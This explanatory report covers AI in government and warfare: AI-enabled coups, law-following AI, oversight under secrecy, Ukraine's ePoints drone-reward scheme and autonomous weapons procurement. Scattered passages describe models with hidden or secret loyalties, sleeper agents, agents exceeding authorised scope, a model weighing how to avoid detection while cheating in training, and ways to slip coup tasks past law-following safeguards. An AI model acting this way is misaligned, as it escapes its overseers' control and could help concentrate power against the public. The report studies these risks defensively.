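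The unit seems to have done its job before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a Channel 12 report that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The American research institute IDA adds that many junior analysts and border sentries also raised the alarm, but their superiors ignored them. Intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that officials were so convinced Hamas was too intimidated to invade that they dismissed contrary evidence or reinterpreted it to fit.

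This is strong evidence that a dissent office can't correct a policy leaders believe in. It is weaker evidence that the unit had good judgement, since an office that must always argue the opposite will sometimes be right by chance. Leaders may also learn to discount an office whose job is to disagree.

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* gives another reason why the warnings failed. Staff passed on single-source reports without context, and no report was persuasive alone. It cites a former head of the devil's advocate unit, who thinks strategic warning has to draw on every source. AI could help by gathering the scattered reports and setting out the case for and against expecting an attack. A human dissenter would then check and sign the result.

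The dissenter would still need a way to make leaders respond. Schneier and Sanders want independent inspectors, backed by law, to enforce rules on how government uses AI, but they note that the Trump administration had already fired agencies' inspectors general. A stronger rule would let a dissenter delay a decision until an official outside the chain of command had read the objection. This would work for an estimate of enemy strength, which can wait a week, but not for a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

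## Who could refuse an unlawful order once soldiers and officials are replaced?

A leader can ignore an adviser's objection, but an order has no effect if soldiers and officials refuse to carry it out. If AI systems replaced them, an unlawful order would fail only if somebody had built the systems to refuse it or had kept enough people in the right posts.

### Why rulers need soldiers to cooperate

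On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon backed down within hours. According to Forethought's July 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Other soldiers did go to the parliament, but refusal by part of an army can still be enough, because it delays the leader.

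Soldiers also watch one another to judge which side will win. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, summarises the theory in political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath, so in a crisis they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or tell a meeting of senior officers that everyone present has agreed to the coup and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the rest opposed the coup, provided the opponents didn't know how many they were.

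If Singh is right, a commander who openly refuses withholds one unit and also shows other commanders that the coup may fail. But soldiers' restraint then owes less to conscience than one might hope. Whether an officer obeys a president might depend on whether the president seems to be winning.

Rulers also need cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it governed.

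### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make this cooperation unnecessary in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, able to surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and to control robots that fully replace soldiers. A small group, or even one person, might then take over an established democracy through AI's singular or secret loyalty to them, or through their exclusive access to it.

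Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce obeys one leader or office instead of the law or the institution. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a dangerous dispute with a rival. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first, and in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program military robots to obey only the president.

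The same thing could happen in government offices. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize his directives, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but he goes ahead. He wanted to automate their posts anyway, so their resignations don't deprive him of people he needs, as resignations normally would.

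An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company might replace his researchers with AI that obeys him, then order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors. The army would later buy weapons that ran on one of them, and auditors might find nothing because their AI was weaker than the company's. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought described the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

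Exclusive access means a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to hack an army's robots, build weapons in secret or outmanoeuvre political opponents. Forethought expects access to narrow because development costs are rising, AI may speed up its own development and let the leading company pull away, and governments may merge rival projects for security reasons. Inside a company, executives could keep the best model for themselves once they no longer needed human researchers to work on it.

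One of the exclusive-access scenarios involves no robots. Most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters with access to advanced hacking tools break into it, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has the army's support. The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station. This scenario requires much less automation than the robot scenarios because the soldiers are still people and only their source of advice has changed.

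When asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10 percent but called the number "very made up", so it is more an expression of concern than a forecast. He reached it by supposing that two necessary steps each had about a 40 percent chance, which would give 16 percent, and then wondered whether to go higher because a coup could come from either a company or a government.

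### Losing control of the state without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how citizens could lose influence over a government even if it never breaks the law. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and workers, as well as the loyalty of soldiers and police. They extended schooling and political rights partly to get a skilled workforce and a motivated army. If AI supplied the labour, tax revenue and security forces, a government would have less reason to make such concessions.

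Citizens have also had revolution as a last resort. An automated security service could predict unrest and break it up before it pressured the government. People might welcome the change at first because it could reduce crime and petty corruption. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

The paper's main historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Such governments often become less responsive to citizens, though strong institutions may be able to resist this tendency. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

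The two arguments call for different remedies. During a coup, somebody gives an unlawful order that a well-designed system could refuse. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such order, because parliament could approve every step. Robots that obeyed the law perfectly would stop the coup, but the government would still no longer need citizens who could withdraw their cooperation.

### How much protection do people provide?

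Human armies are a poor safeguard in much of the world. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 in which soldiers or other elites used or threatened force. Many succeeded because soldiers obeyed an illegal order. In a country with a history of military takeovers, robots that followed the law might be safer than the existing army.

Coups are rare in established democracies, however. Davidson says American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their comrades to be too. Automation therefore most threatens soldiers' check on power in the countries where that check works best, including the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

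People have a worse record of stopping what Davidson calls an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the limits on his power one at a time. Venezuela was a democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, although people still did all the work of its government. Even so, a leader who depends on people has to offer them an ideology or a justification, which limits how openly he can grab power. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that although people have carried out genocide, governments that depended on people eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The need for human cooperation may do more to limit how long a tyranny lasts than to prevent it.

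Governments could also buy AI from several companies. Davidson thinks two independent suppliers would give much of the benefit, because each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties. One company's model might control a robot while the other company's model could shut it down. The companies' own suppliers would have to be independent too, though. If both companies used the same third company's AI to design their products, both products could contain the same hidden loyalty or security flaw.

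Using several suppliers gives much less protection against singular loyalty. A president who openly required every military system to obey him could buy ten obedient systems from ten companies. The companies could refuse to sell, but Davidson thinks they would be in a weak bargaining position.

Davidson points out that if 10 percent of an automated army secretly served a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter would win. Inaction would stop a coup only if the plotter needed the inactive systems. The alternative is to build machines that fight other units based on their own legal judgement, which few governments would want. Forethought suggests two less drastic measures. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that nobody controlled enough for a coup, and people could keep a remote off-switch that worked without the AI's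 cooperation.

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, so a leader who replaced soldiers with AI couldn't count on its obedience either. This might deter a cautious plotter, but it wouldn't protect anyone else, because an agent that ignores its instructions may ignore lawful ones too. Forethought adds that a plotter might use deceptive AI to take power and then lose it to the AI.

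### AI that refuses to break the law

The most developed remedy is law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse orders to break the law, whoever gives them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that such agents be loyal to the people they work for only within legal limits, and that they refuse to use illegal methods even to achieve a lawful goal. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without these limits "AI henchmen" and think a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

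They want the limits built in beforehand because punishment afterwards works badly against governments. Officials often have legal immunity, the state may pay the damages they owe, and a president can pardon them. Human officials still have reasons to hesitate, such as fear of prison, concern for their reputation and ordinary morality. An AI agent trained only to do what its user wants would have none of these reasons by default. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a Cambridge workshop in August 2025. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

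The law would also have to change, because it currently imposes duties only on people and the organisations they act for. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's central innovation is to give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. But nobody can imprison an agent, so its duties would matter mainly as a standard for the engineers who build it and the officials who test it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to give agents no power until they have verified that the agents obey the law even when told to break it.

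Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into computer code. Today's models can read statutes directly, and their legal skills have improved quickly. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3 later earned several A+ grades. However, exams include the relevant facts, and someone planning a coup would hide those facts from the model.

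In choosing which laws AI must follow, O'Keefe and colleagues start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Applying every law strictly would cause problems, since people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws. An army whose supply trucks stopped at every minor breach of regulations would soon demand a way to override them, and a leader could use the same override for more serious violations. Constitutional law matters most in a coup, but it is also some of the vaguest law. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, gave the deliberately silly example that the American constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force.

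Forethought considers three ways an AI system could interpret its rules and finds a danger in each. The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but the writers might have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. It could make its own reasonable reading, but it might act on a loophole no one had anticipated. Or it could predict what a court would decide. If a supreme court claimed all the powers of government for itself, human soldiers would probably ignore it, but AI trained to defer to the court would help it take over. Davidson proposes having AI predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith.

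South Korea shows how hard that prediction could be. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, four months after he declared martial law. A robot outside the parliament would have had to predict the court's ruling in minutes. Human soldiers faced the same problem, but they could reach different answers, and some commanders refused. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse. Buying different models might not help much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

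An AI system told to refuse unlawful orders might not recognise one, because a plotter could divide a coup into tasks that each look lawful. One agent might book buses, another draw up a guard roster and a third schedule maintenance on the parliament's telephones. Forethought warns that some misuse may become apparent only over many sessions, and that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. With a copy of the army's model, they could privately test thousands of versions until one worked, which they couldn't do with a general without the general finding out.

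Law-following AI might also enforce the law too strictly. Filan objected that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of the proposal might lock in too much. He imagined California declaring independence with wide public support but no legal authority. Today a power struggle would decide the outcome, whereas an automated army's response would already be built in, possibly without anyone having consciously chosen it.

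### From lawyers to engineers

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, worries that turning these legal choices into a working system will move power away from government lawyers. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box*, she argues that engineers put values into a system, knowingly or not, when they decide which outcomes it should favour. The engineers may have no training in law or policy, and the lawyers may not understand the technology well enough to question them.

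Government lawyers matter especially in national security because courts hear few cases about it. A lawyer can ask a human official why he wants to carry out a raid, but may be unable to discover which factors influenced an AI system's output. It may also be impossible to trace whether the government or a contractor trained the system on data that it collected without a required warrant. Even before modern AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and gave the court that supervises them an inaccurate account.

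Law-following AI could give lawyers back some of this power, since they could write the rules in ordinary legal language and check the model's answers to test cases. Engineers would still choose how to train the model and have a large say in how many failures were acceptable. Deeks wants lawyers, ethicists, and military and intelligence operators to work closely with the engineers during development and testing. That would help only if the lawyers could stop a system from going into use. A lawyer who first saw a system after the ministry had bought it would be under heavy pressure to approve it.

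Deeks also thinks AI could weaken leaks and interagency disputes as checks on the executive. Both depend on several people knowing about a programme and understanding it well enough to see what is wrong with it. When few officials understand the technology, those who do may fall into groupthink about whether to use it.

### What secrecy does to each remedy

Forethought's July 2026 article adds four proposals for the United States. Agencies would log all their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to bodies such as congressional committees or the court that oversees surveillance. National security whistleblowers would be freer to speak to Congress. The Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI in military and intelligence agencies.

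All of these would operate in places where most information is classified.

| Remedy | What it depends on | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Independent tests, and court rulings to learn from | Outsiders can't test the version in use, and courts seldom rule on secret operations |
| Several suppliers | Companies that notice misuse of their models | Contracts often forbid companies to keep any data about use |
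| Logs | A reader outside the chain of command | Few outsiders have permission to read them |
| Reports to courts and Congress | Recipients who understand the technology | Recipients can't freely ask outside experts for help |
| Whistleblower reform | A person who sees the abuse | Few people see it, and those who do may fear prosecution |
| Audits | Access to the system and its records | The agency can restrict access, and the public may never see the findings |

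Secrecy is a particular problem for having AI predict what a court would decide. Such predictions are most reliable where judges have ruled on many similar cases, but courts have decided very few cases about covert action or secret surveillance. Law-following AI would therefore have the least guidance in the agencies that do this work, which are also where the proposal is most important.

Whistleblower reform has a different weakness. If AI agents replaced the staff of a whole surveillance office, a law protecting whistleblowers there would cover almost nobody. Forethought's 2025 report proposes that AI systems should themselves alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. But a leader with enough control over the system could turn off the alerts, so those bodies would need a way to tell if that had happened.

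Forethought is more hopeful about audits, because AI systems "think out loud" and create records that other AI systems can search. Melissa Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, an American military college, gives a reason for caution in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). She describes an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool indicated that Claude Mythos Preview, while cheating on a training task, was considering how to avoid detection. An auditor who read only the model's answers might have missed this.

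Graves wants intelligence agencies to treat AI systems somewhat like employees with access to secrets. An officer inside the agency would track which data each system used and which reports it influenced, and would periodically vet the systems again. If a system proved untrustworthy, the agency would reopen the judgements it had shaped. This could expose a supplier's secret loyalty or a model that was pursuing its own goals.

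It would be much less useful against singular loyalty, because the officer works for the agency. A system that put the president's orders above the law might look trustworthy to an inspector whose superiors answered to the president. To catch this disloyalty, the inspector would have to test whether the system refused unlawful orders from the top, and be free to take the results to a court or Congress.

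## What would a fully autonomous military-industrial complex be, and how close is it?

In a fully autonomous military-industrial complex, AI would assess a threat, decide which weapon the country needed, design it, run the factory that built it, direct its use and learn from the results. No country was known to have anything like this at the end of 2026. AI does some of the work at most of these stages, but people still decide which threats matter, what to buy and, in almost every case, whom to attack. Ukraine has probably come closest to linking the stages, with a scheme that lets army units exchange verified strikes for new drones, though people still make most of the decisions in it.

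### The loop, stage by stage

Suppose a country worries about a neighbour's navy. Software counts the neighbour's boats in satellite photographs and concludes that the neighbour is preparing a blockade. A second program calculates that 5,000 armed sea drones could break the blockade, and a third designs the drone. An automated factory orders the parts and builds the fleet. A command system then stations the drones along the coast and decides when they fire. After the first clash, the drones' recordings train the software that looks for threats, and the cycle starts again.

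This is a loop because the last step leads automatically back to the first. A ministry that automated every other step would still not have one if someone had to read the results and decide whether to order more weapons.

| Stage | Nearest real example in late 2026 | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the threat | Software that labels objects in images and combines reports | Which threats deserve a response |
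| Writing the requirement | AI that helps staff draft papers and contracts | What to buy, and how much |
| Designing the weapon | Software that generates structural parts | What the weapon is for |
| Running the factory | Robots that print and assemble some parts | How much to build |
| Directing its use | Drones that steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen | Whom to attack |
| Learning from results | Ukraine's library of verified strike videos | What counts as success |

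Threat assessment is one of the most automated stages. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, AI now combines intelligence, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, which shortens decision-making from days to minutes. Those are mostly battlefield decisions. Governments still use estimates and budget debates to judge longer-term threats, such as whether a neighbour's navy will be dangerous in ten years.

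AI has much less influence over the requirement, the document that sets out what a new weapon must do. No government has announced that it lets software decide what its forces need. In the United States, the companies that sell weapons may have more say than any software. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026. SpaceX founder Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich lead the study. Their report, due on 28 January 2027, is meant to identify gaps in what the American military can do and propose ways to fill them. Anduril makes autonomous weapons, so Luckey will help identify gaps that his company could be paid to fill.

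Design and production are partly automated, but nobody has shown a factory that designs and builds a complete weapon without people. Divergent, a Californian manufacturer that works for arms companies, uses software to generate the shapes of structural parts, prints them in metal and has robots assemble them. Engineers still specify what each part must do, and a missile also needs explosives, a motor and electronics. When Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 weapons factory in Ohio in January 2025, it promised about 4,000 jobs.

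The use of weapons may change faster. A Pentagon strategy described in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* includes a project called Agent Network, which is developing AI agents for battle management and decision support. Another project, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways to fight with and against drone swarms. *What happens when war gets automated?*, a commentary by the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks on to a soldier's face and fires, but gives no details.

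American policy forbids using lethal autonomous systems without a senior official's approval, though The Cipher Brief notes that critics expect the speed of machine warfare to eliminate this safeguard. The policy's coverage may also have a gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that commands weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Otherwise, a planning system could choose the targets for a whole fleet of drones while each drone, considered individually, looked like an ordinary remote-controlled one.

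### Ukraine's points scheme

Ukraine launched its points scheme, ePoints, in 2024. After a strike, a unit uploads the drone's video to DELTA, software Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield. Specialists at Brave1, a government programme for defence technology, check the video. If they accept it, the unit gets points, which it can spend on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market.

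According to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills*, drawing on reporting by The Times, a Ukrainian unit earns 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and eight for wounding one. A leaderboard ranks the front-line units. Manufacturers also benefit by learning how well their products work in combat. The founder of one company called the system "very meritocratic".

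The scheme has grown quickly. About 95 percent of drone units had joined by April 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). The Ukrainian report *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн* (Delo.ua) found that more than 400 units had ordered equipment worth 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $750 million) in less than a year. The shop had delivered more than 774,000 items by November, according to defence ministry figures in Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026).

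A rough calculation suggests that the scheme can pay for its own growth. By November, Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points, worth $195 million (Ukrinform, *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати*, 2026). Each point is therefore worth about $115, so killing a soldier earns about $1,400 of equipment and wounding one about $900. Founders Pledge estimates that killing a Russian soldier with drones costs around $1,000. If these figures are right, a unit that kills a soldier can buy more drones than it used.

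The calculation depends on the $1,000 estimate, for which Founders Pledge gives no breakdown. The government's budget and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers also limit the growth, since the government has to pay for the equipment and units can't buy soldiers with points.

Officials influence what units attack by changing the rewards. In autumn 2025 the ministry raised the reward for killing or seriously wounding soldiers. In March 2026 it counted a record 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, and Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the change had "paid off". The higher reward may have contributed, but Ukraine was also using more drones. Recorded drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, according to Averre, who adds that a hit doesn't always destroy the target. All these numbers come from the Ukrainian government.

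Any such points scheme favours results that a camera can record. A unit that deters an attack by being in the right place may have nothing to upload. The ministry has tried to broaden the scheme by adding reconnaissance and ground robot missions, then snipers and air defence, and by introducing a multiplier for new tactics, according to UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated*. Each correction required an official to notice that the scheme did not reward something useful. Software that set the point values itself might detect such gaps sooner, but only if it had some measure of success other than the points.

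The scheme also lacks the first stage of the loop, in which software discovers a threat, because Russia's invasion had already made the threat clear to the government. People fly the drones and check the videos, and brigade commanders choose what to buy. The army still gets its other supplies centrally.

AI has its largest role in the learning stage. Avengers Labs, run by the team behind DELTA, has about five million labelled battlefield images for training software to recognise targets. Its existing system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Ukraine gave Britain access to the platform in August 2026, and 12 of the 92 British defence companies that applied to use it were accepted. Denmark's armed forces got access in November. Countries that aren't fighting in the war are therefore already using recordings from it to train software, which may be less reliable against an enemy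 whose soldiers and vehicles look different.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants a similar connection between combat and buying. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the American military. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he cited Ukraine as a lesson in adapting quickly, and that the command would have "service-like authorities". In practice, these are powers over money and purchases that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. U.S. Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, had already created a separate body with the same name in April.

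Project Agincourt, a preparatory effort, will bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move purchasing decisions closer to front-line units. Its leaders told companies in October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in large numbers and which to cut (The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*).

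This could correct a failing. The Army spent about a decade trying to pair its Apache helicopters with an unsuitable drone, and a command that judged equipment by its performance might have stopped much sooner. But if good results in combat lead to large orders, a company gains when the military uses its product in a war. Exercises reduce this incentive if buyers take their results as seriously as those from combat.

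Hegseth's plan would automate weapons far more than decisions. He wants new career paths for people who specialise in autonomous warfare. Soldiers and company engineers would still judge what works. But if a front-line unit and a manufacturer could agree on a new weapon within weeks, lawyers and budget staff might not see it until the unit was already using it.

The command also doesn't exist yet. In October the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it "a concept" (*Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026). The target date is 1 October 2027. The president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchases may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed its own version, with weaker purchasing powers.

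### Why such a loop might keep itself going

People would still profit from an automated loop. A company that sells sea drones makes more money when the ministry's software finds more hostile boats. If the same company supplies that software, it has a reason to set a low threshold for alarms. Its engineers have to set the threshold somewhere and can easily defend a low one as caution, so nobody has to falsify anything.

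Software that looks for threats can also make a danger seem to grow. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless boats as hostile. A country that watches 1,000 of its neighbour's harmless boats gets 10 false alarms. If it starts watching 10,000, it gets 100, even though the neighbour has done nothing new. If the country's defence ministry treats the number of alarms as a measure of danger and buys more sensors whenever it rises, the number will keep rising. The KGB's search for signs of nuclear war had a similar flaw, because the officers who had to report alarming signs kept finding them.

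Training on past threats could make this worse. If a drone sinks a fishing boat that the software mistook for a gunboat, and nobody investigates, the recording may enter the training data as a confirmed gunboat. The next version would then be more likely to make the same mistake. Ukraine's specialists could catch some such errors when they check the videos, which is a strong reason to keep people in that job even if software could do it faster.

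*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains how a country could become unable to leave such a loop. In its account, AI systems start with emails and administrative tasks, then take over complex projects and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace, people need still more of it to keep up, and they gradually lose the skills to take back control. A military without AI would be outmatched, so governments would in effect have to rely on automated defence. In this scenario, officials hand over power without any machine seizing it, in small steps that each seem sensible because they save time or money.

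The same paper advises governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to bring AI carefully into command, because Hendrycks and colleagues consider both increasingly essential to military strength. They also want people to keep meaningful control. But their advice shows how hard the trap would be to avoid, because a government could understand the danger of dependence and still decide that dependence was safer than falling behind.

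Leaders might also be afraid to back down. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which governments program "red lines" into their drones. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it technically difficult, and their citizens see stopping as weakness. The machines can go on fighting even as the people they were defending die.

In the scenario, robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, so countries depend less on trade with one another and lose a reason to keep the peace. They then prepare for war, which leads their rivals to do the same. A second scenario in the paper comes closer to an autonomous arms industry. Companies own robots that can mine materials and build more robots, and governments come to fear them. The companies lobby for higher defence spending and for permission to defend their countries themselves, until one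 company attacks a foreign drone base without authorization.

These scenarios show how events could follow from one another, but they aren't evidence that the events are likely. Withdrawal also doesn't always look weak. The United States and the Soviet Union scrapped whole classes of missile in the late 1980s, and their leaders presented it as an achievement. It helped that both sides gave up weapons together and could inspect each other's sites. A promise to remove a red line from a drone's software would be harder to verify, because an army could put the line back in minutes.

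### A simple model of an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and Quaker who died in 1953, described arms races with a pair of equations. If x is one country's stock of arms and y is its rival's, the first country's stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here k is how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms. The restraint a comes from cost and fatigue, which grow with the country's own arsenal. The last term, g, is a standing grievance that would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons. The rival has an equation of the same form.

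If the two countries are identical and start with equal stocks, y always equals x, and one equation describes both:

dx/dt = kx − ax + g

Arms stop growing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

x = g / (a − k)

This level exists only if restraint is stronger than reaction. With k = 0.5 and g = 1, the result depends on a as follows.

| Restraint (a) | a − k | Where each country's arms settle |
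|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Nowhere: they grow at a steady rate |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | Nowhere: they grow faster and faster |

Reducing restraint by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, triples the final level of arms to 10. Automation could weaken restraint if drones cost less than ships and no soldiers died in them. It could also strengthen the reaction to a rival, k. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.7, with restraint still at 0.8, also brings the final level of arms to 10.

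If automation doubled all three numbers, the countries would reach the same level of arms in half the time. The danger comes from speeding up the buildup but not the cuts, for example if software could order new drones within hours while a decision to cut them still took years of debate. Automation could also make an arms race milder. Better surveillance might show a government that its rival was building less than it feared, which would lower k or g.

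The numbers are invented, and the model illustrates a mechanism but does not forecast anything. Real countries are never identical, and they run out of money, sign treaties or change governments. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. An automated complex would fit the equations better than a human government does, because it could leave out the people whose job is to stop and think.

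### What still interrupts the loop

Sceptics reply that people and profit drive the military-industrial complex, and that talk of autonomous machines distracts from them. William Hartung, a Quincy Institute researcher who has criticised the American arms industry for decades, argues that contractors keep military budgets high through lobbying and campaign donations. They also spread jobs across many congressional districts and hire former officials, and none of these methods requires AI.

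Recent American contracts support his argument. SpaceX won $4.16 billion to develop satellites that track aircraft and $2.29 billion for a military data network. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Space Force had abandoned "meaningful competition" in these programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Officials made those awards, and Musk, whose company won them, now helps advise the Pentagon on what it needs next.

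Hartung's account is compatible with the fear of an autonomous loop. People who profit from high spending would have little reason to slow down software that recommended more of it, and they could present its recommendations as neutral calculation more easily than a lobbyist's. They might build the loop out of self-interest, and automation could then remove some of the staff who would have questioned it.

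Physical shortages are a firmer obstacle. Software can order a thousand missiles in a second, but factories still have to make the rocket motors. The Senate Appropriations Committee found in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military operations of 2026 had exposed low stocks of munitions and persistent limits on what American industry could produce. The Carnegie study of military AI predicts that shortages of key parts will last even in a total war. Robots could eventually relieve the shortage of factory workers, but they would need minerals and parts too.

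Congress has also slowed the Pentagon's plans. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its office for autonomous weapons, which had received roughly $226 million before (Inside Government Contracts (2026)). Hegseth said he wanted to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the request included $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", in which machines work together.

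The administration hoped to get most of the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The start-up money for the Autonomous Warfare Command depends on the same bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Congress had not advanced the bill by mid-November. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*), and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time for it. The Senate committee instead offered the group $3 billion through the ordinary budget. Both chambers must still agree to that, and the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December (UA.News, *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*).

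This is good evidence that a legislature can still interrupt the loop, but weaker evidence that legislators want to. The $3 billion is less than 6 percent of what the Pentagon asked for, but about 13 times what the group had before. The Senate committee objected mainly to one-off funding and wanted steady increases every year. It described its own bill's total as the largest ordinary annual defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation. Eisenhower's warning covered politicians as well as arms makers, and members of Congress have weapons factories in their districts.

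Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. Congress would have to approve much of that change too, so it could still block it.

However, if AI wrote the threat assessment and the requirement, a congressional committee voting on the weapon would need access to both systems, or to people who understood them, to judge whether it was necessary. Private companies would hold much of that knowledge. In November, President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asked for information about their work and to coordinate with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

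## How far should automation go, and where have limits been set?

By December 2026 governments had done far more to limit automated weapons than automated analysis or staff work. American policy covers who may approve an autonomous weapon and who may launch a nuclear one, but it barely addresses whether software may write an intelligence estimate or clear a staff paper. Opinion on where to stop is roughly divided among people who want to automate as much as possible, people who would split the work between humans and machines, and people who want to forbid certain functions outright.

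### Automating as much as possible

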